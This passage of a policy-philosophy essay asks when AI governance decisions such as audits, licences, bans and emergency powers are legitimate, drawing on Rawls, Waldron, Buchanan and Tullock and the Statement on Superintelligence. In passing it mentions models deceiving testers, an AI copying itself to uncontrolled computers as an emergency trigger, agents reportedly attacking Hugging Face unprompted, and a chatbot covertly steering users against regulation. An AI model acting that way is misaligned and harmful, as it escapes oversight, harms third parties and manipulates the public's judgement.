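Audits could also make stricter measures more likely, because they produce evidence. Suppose an audit finds a serious fault 60 per cent of the time if a catastrophe is coming, and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. Each fault found would then multiply a group's estimated odds of a catastrophe by six. After faults in two independent audits, the most sceptical group would raise its estimate from 0.1 to about 3.5 per cent and support licences. The group at 2 per cent would go to about 42 per cent and support a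 halt. But a single clean audit would lower the most worried group's estimate from 20 to 10 per cent, and that group would no longer support a halt.

This works only if the groups agree beforehand on what a fault would mean, and they often don't. Stix and Maas ask whether the failures of today's systems are small-scale examples of the problems more advanced AI would cause, or whether that comparison is unwarranted. A model that deceives its testers may look like an early warning to one group and an ordinary, fixable engineering problem to another. Groups that interpret audits differently can support the same ones for years without getting closer to agreement on licences or a halt.

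## Whether a legitimate decision requires agreement

People who disagree about AI can still agree to audits because audits impose little on anyone. Banning the most advanced systems would impose much more, and so would deciding to build them, since everyone would then have to live with the danger. Somebody will object either way. Philosophers have based legitimacy, the right to go ahead despite such objections, on four main grounds: reasons everyone could accept, a fair vote, the consent of people at risk, and good results.

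### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that political power is fully legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. He expected reasonable people to disagree on many questions because evidence is complex and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. He therefore applied his strictest demands only to constitutional essentials and basic justice, which he thought did not include many ordinary laws, such as those on pollution.

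A duty to report AI incidents resembles a pollution law, but permission to build a system that might take control from elected governments is closer to a constitutional question, because it could end citizens' self-government. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Rawls's standard to rule by a superintelligent system. If citizens cannot follow the system's reasoning, nobody can justify its decisions to them with reasons they share.

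The main difficulty is that Rawls wanted citizens to argue about such fundamental matters from common sense and uncontroversial science. Forecasts of losing control of AI are controversial, so a strict reader of Rawls would exclude them. But forecasts that all will go well are just as controversial, and excluding both would leave no basis for a decision. One reply is that the disagreement among experts is an uncontroversial fact, so citizens could start from it and argue about how to act when nobody knows the odds.

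Gerald Gaus dropped the demand for shared reasons in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). On his account, people may judge a rule by their own values and beliefs, but each person, after reasoning well, must find it better than having no rule on the matter. Otherwise the rule has no authority over that person. In the previous section's invented example, the most sceptical group gained from audits and lost from licences, so only audits would pass Gaus's test.

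Critics object that Gaus's approach gives a veto to whoever dislikes regulation most. Gaus accepted that it leans towards limited government, and defended this by saying that people owe others a justification for coercing them but not for leaving them alone. That defence is weaker when the regulated activity is dangerous, because a company that builds something that might kill its neighbours is not leaving them alone. Andrew Lister argued in *Public Justification and the Limits of State Action* (2010) that this lean comes from applying the test of justification to laws. If citizens apply it to reasons instead, they set aside the reasons that some reasonable people reject and decide on the rest, so having no law has no special advantage.

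### A fair vote

Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), started from situations in which people need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. He thought majority voting respects them because it gives each person's view the most weight it can have while counting everyone's equally. The losers have to accept the decision, but they don't have to pretend they were persuaded. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom the legal scholar Vermeule quotes, said more bluntly that the minority gives way because it knows it is a minority, without believing it is wrong.

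On this view, a narrow majority is enough. The political economist Anthony Downs, whose argument appears in Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, pointed out that any higher threshold lets a minority block the majority, which gives each minority member's vote more weight than a majority member's. The Senate's 60-vote rule gives this advantage to opponents of AI laws, and requiring a two-thirds vote to lift a prohibition on AI would give it to people who want to keep the prohibition.

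*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes an argument for voting on the values that AI systems should follow. If we knew the correct moral answer, we could justify building it into a system on the grounds that it is correct. Since we don't know it, supporters of democratic approaches hope to rely on a political justification instead.

The usual objection to majority rule is that a majority can oppress a minority. Waldron replied that losing a vote is not in itself oppression, and that the judges who might protect a minority also disagree about rights and decide by majority. He thought oppression was most likely when the people voting on a right were a different group from the people whose rights were at stake.

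With catastrophic AI risk, the people who decide and the people who bear the risk are very different groups. American voters could approve a system that might kill people in Brazil, who can't vote in American elections, and harm future generations, who can't vote anywhere. Waldron had in mind a single society with working democratic institutions, and no such institutions exist for the whole world.

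### The consent of people at risk

A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would help them. It seems odd to ask less of a company that exposes everyone on Earth to a danger. *The Right to AI* (2025) relies on a modest version of this idea, that people should have some input into decisions that affect them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario with a much stricter version, in which a social taboo forbids highly capable, general AI systems from doing anything that affects a person without that person's prior consent. Narrower systems, such as social media algorithms, are exempt.

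Taken literally, a rule requiring consent from everyone put at risk would prohibit almost every activity. Every driver, for example, puts pedestrians at some small risk without asking them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians accept traffic because they also benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

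Hansson's test focuses on whether everyone gets a fair share of the benefits rather than whether everyone has agreed. A government could influence this, for example by making AI companies share their profits or compensate people who lose their jobs. But it could not compensate anyone after human extinction, and people disagree about whether superintelligence would benefit most people at all.

Consent also has to be informed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people cannot commit themselves to something they do not understand. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because even its developers cannot fully explain it.

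Restrictions also expose people to risk. A patient with an incurable disease might live if AI found a treatment in time, and nobody would have asked that patient to consent to a pause. If everyone could veto both being endangered by AI and being denied its benefits, neither building it nor prohibiting it would be permissible.

### Good results

Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, and output legitimacy comes from government for the people, meaning that it solves their common problems effectively. He was thinking of the European Union, whose citizens have only a weak sense of being one people but still need some problems solved together. An AI rule that few voters had asked for could have output legitimacy if it kept people safe.

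One objection is that being right does not give anyone the authority to govern. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* reports that the philosopher Daniel Viehoff rejects the inference from expert knowledge to political authority, without denying that experts know more. Thomas Christiano adds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise, which a wise but secretive regulator would not do.

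Scharpf relied on elections, independent agencies and negotiation among affected interests, rather than officials' own claims of success, to keep governments working for the public. Judging governments by results might also favour democracy, since Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group deliberating together can outperform individual experts. But nobody can see a catastrophe that a rule prevented, so officials who claimed output legitimacy for such a rule would be asking for trust before anyone could check whether they deserved it.

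### How many votes to require

Someone designing an institution still needs to choose a voting threshold. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a method in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they imagine a self-interested person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which side of later decisions he will be on.

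This person faces two costs. External costs are the harm he suffers when others decide against his wishes. They are highest if any member can act for the whole group, fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, where he can veto anything. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of bargains that never happen. They rise slowly at first, because a group assembling a majority can replace anyone who asks for too much. They rise steeply near unanimity, because each remaining voter can hold out for a larger share of the gains. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

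The model does not favour half the votes over any other share, and Buchanan and Tullock thought 51 per cent not much better than 49. In *The Rule of Unanimity* they conclude that only decision costs justify accepting less than unanimity. Without those costs, losers could be compensated. For example, residents who suffer from a factory's smoke could pay for its filter, and everybody would gain. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship would be the most efficient system if only decision costs counted, but the dictator could then impose very large external costs. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) stresses that Buchanan did not want to give every individual a veto over everyday politics.

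A simple formula illustrates the trade-off, although Buchanan and Tullock drew curves and did not use these figures. Let q be the share of votes required, and let external costs be A × (1 − q) and decision costs be B ÷ (1 − q). A reflects how much harm other people's decisions could do, and B reflects how hard it is to reach agreement. When A is larger than B, the sum of the two costs is lowest at q = 1 − √(B/A). If A is 100 and B is 16, the best threshold is 60 per cent.

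### What a catastrophic stake changes

Suppose people are voting on whether to allow a dangerous AI system that is otherwise prohibited. For someone who fears the system, being outvoted could mean dying in a catastrophe, so A is much higher, say 1,600. Long negotiations only delay the system's benefits, so B stays at 16. The best threshold is now 90 per cent.

If the system is legal unless people vote to restrict it, being outvoted means living with a restriction one dislikes, so A stays at 100. But the danger continues while people bargain, so B rises, say to 64, and the best threshold falls to 20 per cent. The table gives the total cost at each threshold.

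| Votes required | Ordinary decision | Vote to allow a dangerous system | Vote to restrict a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 1,300 | **160** |
| 50% | 82 | 832 | 178 |
| 60% | **80** | 680 | 200 |
| 75% | 89 | 464 | 281 |
| 90% | 170 | **320** | 650 |
| 95% | 325 | 400 | 1,285 |

The thresholds of 90 and 20 per cent both give a small minority the power to stop a system, although they look contradictory. If 90 per cent must agree to allow a system, a little over 10 per cent can keep it prohibited. Under the other threshold, 20 per cent can restrict it.

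A person who fears restriction more than AI would use different numbers. If he believes that a pause would let China dominate the world, the disaster for him is being outvoted by supporters of the pause. For a vote to restrict AI, he would set A at 1,600 and B at 16, and would want a 90 per cent threshold. People need to estimate the danger on each side to choose the threshold, but they disagree about those estimates.

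Buchanan and Tullock hoped that people could agree on rules more easily than on decisions, because nobody can tell which rule will favour them over many future votes. That uncertainty disappears when a rule covers a single issue that everyone can already see coming. The head of an AI company and a campaigner for a pause both know which voting threshold would help them. A rule covering every technology that might kill millions of people could restore some of the uncertainty, since a person who welcomes advanced AI may be frightened of engineered viruses. Their approach also fails, as they acknowledged, in a society split into permanent camps, one of them clearly stronger.

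The shape of the curves is also an assumption. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) presents versions of the model with differently shaped costs and with more than one best threshold.

Buchanan and Tullock expected a rational person to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could severely harm him. Their example is a landowner who wants to use a plot for something the zoning rules forbid, and who may need the agreement of nearly all the owners nearby. They worried mainly about governments taking away people's rights, and someone with the same worry could use the example to argue against AI regulation. But a company that wants to build superintelligence is also like the landowner, with the rest of humanity as its neighbours.

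### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal to put AI developers in the landowner's position is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until it also has "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

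By the end of that month almost 65,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The institute also sponsored a poll to accompany the Statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets 64 per cent who thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable against 5 per cent who supported the "status quo of unregulated development". Neither description matches the answers that people chose. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which reports the firm's survey of 2,000 American adults, the results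 for "superhuman AI" were:

- 64 per cent were "not bought in", which means they chose either that it should "never be developed" or that it should be "developed only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe";
- 16 per cent were "bought in", which means they wanted it developed "through normal business processes" or "as quickly as possible";
- 16 per cent were "ambiguous".

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 per cent into 30 per cent who said "never" and 34 per cent who wanted confirmation of safety first. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) shows that the 5 per cent included only those who answered "as quickly as possible".

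A fairer comparison is therefore 64 to 16, which is still a four-to-one majority. But the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone who did not pick the fastest option, even people content with normal business processes and people with no clear view. Respondents had also just rated a list of benefits and risks, including human extinction, and this may have affected their answers.

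The poll gives some idea of how hard the second condition would be to meet. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, everyone who had wanted confirmation accepted it, and everyone in the ambiguous group came to support it, support would reach 66 per cent. If "strong" buy-in meant three-quarters of the public, the prohibition would stay until some of the people who now say "never" changed their minds. The Statement does not give a figure or specify whether the public is American or global. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that "We did", but the poll surveyed only Americans.

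### Criticism of the buy-in condition

Most published criticism has concerned the prohibition or the safety condition. Zvi Mowshowitz collects much of the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Statement counterproductive and argued that any real version would need a global body with almost unchecked power. He objected especially to waiting until superintelligence is "proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule.

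The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared aim first and work out policies later. Tegmark compared the Statement to early calls to ban child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to apply. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, argued that many opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a prohibition would stop very little in the meantime.

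One of Mowshowitz's readers challenged the buy-in condition by asking whether any technology had ever met it. People panicked about the printing press, cars and television, and a society that had waited for public approval might never have adopted any of them. The comparison is limited because a household that distrusted television could decline to buy one, whereas nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that escaped control. But the public has misjudged new technologies before, and the condition would make such a mistake legally binding.

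Stuart Russell, another AI scientist who signed the Statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. His description defends only the first condition, scientific consensus, which would be enough if safety were all that mattered. The second condition makes sense only if people should have a say over a technology that would transform their lives, even if it is safe.

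The four theories disagree about whether to require strong public buy-in. A strict believer in consent would find it insufficient, because a dissenting minority would still be exposed to the risk. Waldron would accept an ordinary majority, since demanding more would give opponents extra weight. Someone who cares only about results would require public support only as far as it helps the policy work. A follower of Rawls might support something like the requirement if superintelligence threatened self-government, but would look at which reasons people could accept rather than how many approve in a poll.

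Developers could also try to manufacture the approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalled hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it build the technology. This suggests some developers already thought they needed public acceptance. An advertising campaign that raised support from 16 to 70 per cent would not amount to informed consent, so the condition would need some test of what people understood, perhaps through deliberation among randomly chosen citizens.

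### Who has to win agreement

The signatories want agreement before anyone may proceed, whereas in the United States companies may build what they like until a law stops them, and most such laws need 60 senators. The default can decide the outcome even when opinion is the same. Suppose 55 per cent of voters, and of senators, want superintelligence prohibited and 45 per cent want it allowed. It stays prohibited if a ban is already in place and lifting it takes a two-thirds vote, but it stays legal if there is no ban and imposing one takes 60 per cent.

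Each default has a principle behind it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) places the burden on developers, who need a better reason to create general intelligence than being able to. It argues that such intelligence may be dangerous whatever goals a system has, so making AI follow human values would not settle whether anyone should build it. The paper does not conclude, however, that governments should prohibit it. Gaus holds the opposite principle, that whoever wants to coerce people has to justify it to them.

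Reversibility gives some reason to favour the signatories' default, because a legislature can later lift a prohibition but nobody can undo an extinction. Lifting a prohibition does not reverse all its effects, however. People whom new medicines would have saved will have died, and a rival country may have gained a lead. The argument is therefore strongest for a short delay to a system that carries a substantial risk. Emergencies complicate it further, since a government may have to act before anyone can measure agreement.

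The case for a default also differs between AI systems. A hiring tool can harm many people unfairly, but courts can order compensation and the company can withdraw the tool. Requiring two-thirds of the public to approve every such tool would be unreasonable. The Statement applies to only one kind of system, which nobody has built yet, though people would have to agree on which systems count as that kind before they could enforce a prohibition.

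### Who defines the catastrophe

Even the definition of "catastrophe" can favour one side. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a small and unusual group has largely defined "existential risk", the field's term for threats to humanity's existence or future. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the belief that technology could make humans into something better), total utilitarianism (the view that we should create as much well-being as possible) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future often matter most).

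The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Under this definition, a world where people lived peacefully and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence, even if the ban kept everyone safe.

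These values can also dominate a calculation without anyone noticing. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people could still be born on Earth. If all of them count, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, it is worth 8. Two officials could agree on every fact about a policy and still disagree that much about its value.

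Cremer and Kemp present evidence that the outlook is rare. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they argue that relying on it alone is risky and undemocratic when the subject is everybody's future. In the 2024 version, they add that the view matches the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk.

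Some early readers denied that any single approach dominates the field. A simpler reply is that people can fear extinction without holding these values. A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI, and few of them are likely to be transhumanists. Cremer and Kemp would accept this, since they consider the study of global catastrophes vital and want researchers to separate it from theories about the ideal future. The Statement on Superintelligence partly achieves this separation, because its signatories include religious leaders who have little in common with Bostrom.

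Other readers accepted parts of the criticism but rejected democratic control as the remedy. If donors needed broad agreement before funding research, they could hardly support work on dangers that most people had not yet noticed, as was once the case with AI risk. This is a good argument for letting a minority investigate what it likes, but not for letting it decide which risks everyone else must bear or which technologies they must give up.

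## Urgent risk and people's right to judge for themselves

People who see a danger before everyone else can try to convince the public or act without its agreement. Convincing people takes time, and there may not be enough if a catastrophe is only months away. But a government that acts without public agreement denies people a say in something that could change or end their lives, and so does a company that builds a dangerous system without it.

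### What judging for oneself involves

A citizen takes part in public deliberation autonomously if she forms her judgement from true information and reasons, nobody manipulates her while she forms it, and her judgement then counts in the decision. Any of these conditions can fail while the others are met. For example, someone abroad may have studied American AI models closely but have no vote on them.

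Other people can affect her judgement, or disregard it, in several ways:

- Informing: a regulator publishes all the results of a safety test, including those that weaken the case for regulation.
- Persuading: a campaigner argues openly that the results justify a pause, and gives reasons that people can check and reject.
- Manipulating: an AI company runs a chatbot that poses as neutral while steering users away from supporting regulation.
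- Overruling: a government stops a company from training a model although most citizens want it to continue.

Manipulation is hard to tell from persuasion. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and choose. By this definition, an appeal to fear can be legitimate, since someone who feels nothing on hearing that her children may die has probably not understood the claim. But a campaigner who chooses a frightening image to stop people from asking how likely the danger is would be manipulating them.

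A government acts paternalistically when it overrules someone for their own good, for example by forbidding an adult to use an AI companion that makes them lonelier. Stopping a company from releasing an AI system that endangers others is not paternalistic towards the company, but it may be paternalistic towards citizens who understand the danger and want the system anyway.

### The case for acting first

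John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce someone only to prevent harm to others, and he thought a definite risk of harm was enough. This "harm principle" protects a climber who risks his own life from coercion, but not a company whose product could kill people who never bought it. If the risk is human extinction, those people cannot opt out individually.

Mill also described an official who sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only possibly dangerous, the official should warn him and let him choose. AI fits neither case well, because the danger is uncertain and everyone shares it.

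The philosopher Hans Jonas thought uncertainty was a reason for more caution. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that when humanity's survival is at stake, people should give predictions of doom more weight than predictions of bliss. He thought imagining the worst shows people what they would lose. On his view, nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, even though a person may bet his own savings at long odds.

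Jonas's rule is harder to apply when predictions of doom conflict. One person fears superintelligence, and another fears that a dictatorship will build it first because democracies hesitated. The rule gives them no way to choose between these fears. Jonas also speculated that a well-meaning elite might impose necessary sacrifices better than a democracy could, which is what worries people who value their right to judge for themselves.

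In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom made a more general case for acting first. He compared inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn and cannot put back. Most have been white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, "easy nukes", physics allows anyone to build a nuclear bomb from common materials. Some people would use one, and governments could not rely on deterrence or good sense to stop them.

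Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, preventive policing and global governance are limited, and people have many different motives. Making a vulnerable world safe would therefore take far more policing and global governance. If a technology that destructive were easy to make, the police might have to watch everyone.

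Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, because he had seen no data series showing this for guns, germs or hacking. He also warned that extreme cases make bad law. Hanson's first point does not refute the hypothesis, since no data series could reveal an unprecedented invention in advance. But the hypothesis does not specify which technology would be the black ball, so a government that accepted it would still need evidence about AI in particular.

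AI may also change faster than the public can debate it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in only four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A public debate that takes four years may reach a conclusion about systems that no longer matter.

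### Deliberating before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency*, the literary scholar Elaine Scarry (2012) argues that people can act quickly and still deliberate if they do their thinking in advance and build the results into habits, procedures and laws. One of her examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A bystander has minutes to save someone whose heart has stopped, and can act at once because doctors worked out the steps beforehand and the bystander practised them in a class. In a passage in The Fortnightly Review, Scarry says governments often make a "spurious claim" that fast action leaves no time for ordinary deliberation.

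Elaine Scarry's main concern is nuclear weapons. Frykholm (2012), in *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry*, recounts the political scientist Clinton Rossiter's prediction that the nuclear age would be a "chronic emergency" in which citizens would hand ever more power to presidents and prime ministers. AI could have a similar effect, because a danger that grows with each new model has no obvious end.

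A legislature could follow Scarry and decide now which events would justify emergency action on AI, such as a model copying itself to computers its developer does not control. The law would specify which official may act, what she may order, and when her powers lapse. She could then shut down a system within hours, using powers the public had already debated for months.

This works best for emergencies that people can foresee. Cardiac arrests are much alike, whereas an AI catastrophe might not resemble anything in the plan, or might develop so gradually that no single event triggers the plan. Legislators would also have to agree on the triggers beforehand, though that is easier than agreeing on how likely they are, because someone who thinks AI will never copy itself in this way loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

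Others would rather leave the decision to those who understand the danger best. The philosopher David Estlund objects to this in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he imagines telling the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Like Daniel Viehoff, he denies that expert knowledge brings political authority. He also thinks any method of picking the wise would be open to reasonable objections, because the chosen group might share a bias that nobody has identified. AI specialists are an obvious example, since many work for companies that profit from AI and others entered the field because they already feared it.

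Estlund does allow for emergencies. He suggests that after a plane crash, a passenger would be wrong to refuse a flight attendant's request for help with the injured, so she has authority over him whether or not he consents. But every passenger can see that the plane has crashed. People who want emergency action on AI are asking for the same authority over a public in which many don't believe there is an emergency.

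Even justified emergency powers can last too long. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended it repeatedly, and it ended only in November 2017, after a new law had made several of the powers permanent. In the United States, presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979. Officials have a reason to keep such powers, because voters will blame them for a disaster that follows repeal but may never notice the harm done by keeping a power too long. Officials would find it especially hard to declare an AI emergency over, because people would still know how to build dangerous systems.

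### A test for waiting

Both sides accept that waiting has costs and benefits, so a simple calculation can show where they part. Suppose a legislature can restrict a dangerous kind of AI system now, or spend t months consulting the public first. It should wait if

G > h × t × L

where G is the expected gain from a better and more widely accepted decision, h is the monthly probability of a harm that the restriction would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

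Suppose, using invented figures, that the possible loss L is 10,000 units, the gain from waiting G is 30 units and the delay t is six months. If the monthly chance of the loss, h, is 0.01 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.0001 × 6 × 10,000 = 6 units, and the legislature should wait. If h is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 600 units, and it should act at once. The expected loss equals the gain when h is 0.05 per cent. For the same gain of 30 units, a legislator who believes h is 0.01 per cent could justify waiting up to 30 months, while one who believes it is 1 per cent could justify waiting only about nine days.

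People who disagree about whether to consult the public turn out to disagree about h, or how dangerous the next six months are. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

Even people who agree about the overall danger can disagree about h. Suppose two legislators both think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next ten years. If one thinks the danger is spread evenly, h is about 0.09 per cent, the expected loss from waiting six months is about 53 units, and she will want to act. If the other thinks all the danger falls in the last five years, he expects no loss from waiting now, provided the legislature can still act in time. Forecasting when AI will become dangerous therefore matters as much as forecasting whether it will.

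People can also disagree about G. A legislator who expects lobbyists to use the six months to weaken the law might set G below zero and refuse to wait even if h were tiny. Another might value giving people a say for its own sake and set G much higher. Whoever sets the official value of h effectively decides whether the public gets a say, so Estlund's question applies to that choice too.

### Measures that buy time

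A temporary restriction can protect people while they deliberate. Adding this option to the test means also counting what people lose while any restriction is in force, such as earlier access to medicines. Suppose these losses are 2 units a month and a temporary restriction prevents 99 per cent of the harm. The table shows the total expected loss from each option over the six months, including the loss of G if the legislature adopts a permanent law without consultation.

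| Option | h = 0.01% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent law now | 42 | 42 |
| Consult for six months without protection | 6 | 600 |
| Restrict temporarily and consult for six months | 12 | 18 |

The temporary restriction is the best option for the worried legislator, and for the unworried one it is only 6 units worse than her favourite. They could compromise on it even though their estimates of h differ by a factor of 100. This depends on the restriction itself doing little harm. If it caused a loss of 100 units a month, even the worried legislator would do slightly better to wait without protection, losing 600 units instead of 606.

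Some effects of a restriction last after legislators lift it. For example, developers could stockpile computing power while the restriction is in force, then make a sudden leap when it ends. An expiry date would reduce the danger of temporary powers becoming permanent, especially if renewal required a new vote, but it can also fall at the worst time.

The most prominent proposal to buy time came from Amodei (2026), the head of an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI safer. He wants to slow down now because AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire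 internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He does not propose halting training, and he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Under the test, extra time then would have produced only a small G. He also welcomes "more time for the necessary public deliberations".

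Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since limits on everyone's progress could help a leading developer keep its position. He acknowledges that coordination would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Under the proposal, companies would also act before the public has decided. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that passing laws takes time, so developers should set voluntary standards in parallel.

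In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would have development resume as slowly as the United States could manage.

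Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Amodei expects a slowdown of a year or two to remove much of the danger, while Lifland expects it mostly to postpone the danger. Both could therefore support a short slowdown but disagree about whether to end it on schedule.

### What frightening messages do

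Campaigners who want people to agree sooner have to decide how much to frighten them. One common objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news items about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in one newspaper style so that the items would differ in subject but not in style.

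Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely throughout. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, the only sign of distraction. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

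An experiment with five headlines cannot show the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that politicians and funders might be distracted even if ordinary readers are not, and that the experiments do not show how institutions set their agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention. Still, the evidence gives campaigners little reason to hide the worst risks in order to protect concern about the others.

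Fear may not be the best way to win support for action. In an earlier experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential risk increased people's sense of danger the most, but a hopeful one increased their support for regulation the most, partly because it made them think regulation would work.

Messages about extinction also seem to motivate people less than messages about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children did best overall, and existential risk did worst.

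Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The test doesn't establish any of these explanations. It also measures only relative appeal, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade many people. And people who choose a message in a survey wouldn't necessarily sign a petition.

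Their advice raises the problem of manipulation. They recommend using the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that stories of AI-related suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They also hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for measures against AI risk more broadly. A campaign can honestly offer different people different reasons to support the same audit. But if it wins parents' support by citing child safety and doesn't tell them that the audit is mainly meant to prevent loss of control over AI, they cannot judge whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

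Real incidents may make such tactics less necessary. When the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI, it expected that it could start from people's everyday worries and move on to catastrophe. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that catastrophic risks became plausible to participants only once it introduced a real example of harm, the attack on Hugging Face. Participants then brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though Engagious had acknowledged in its script that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Telling people about an actual attack informs them, provided they also hear that nobody was hurt.

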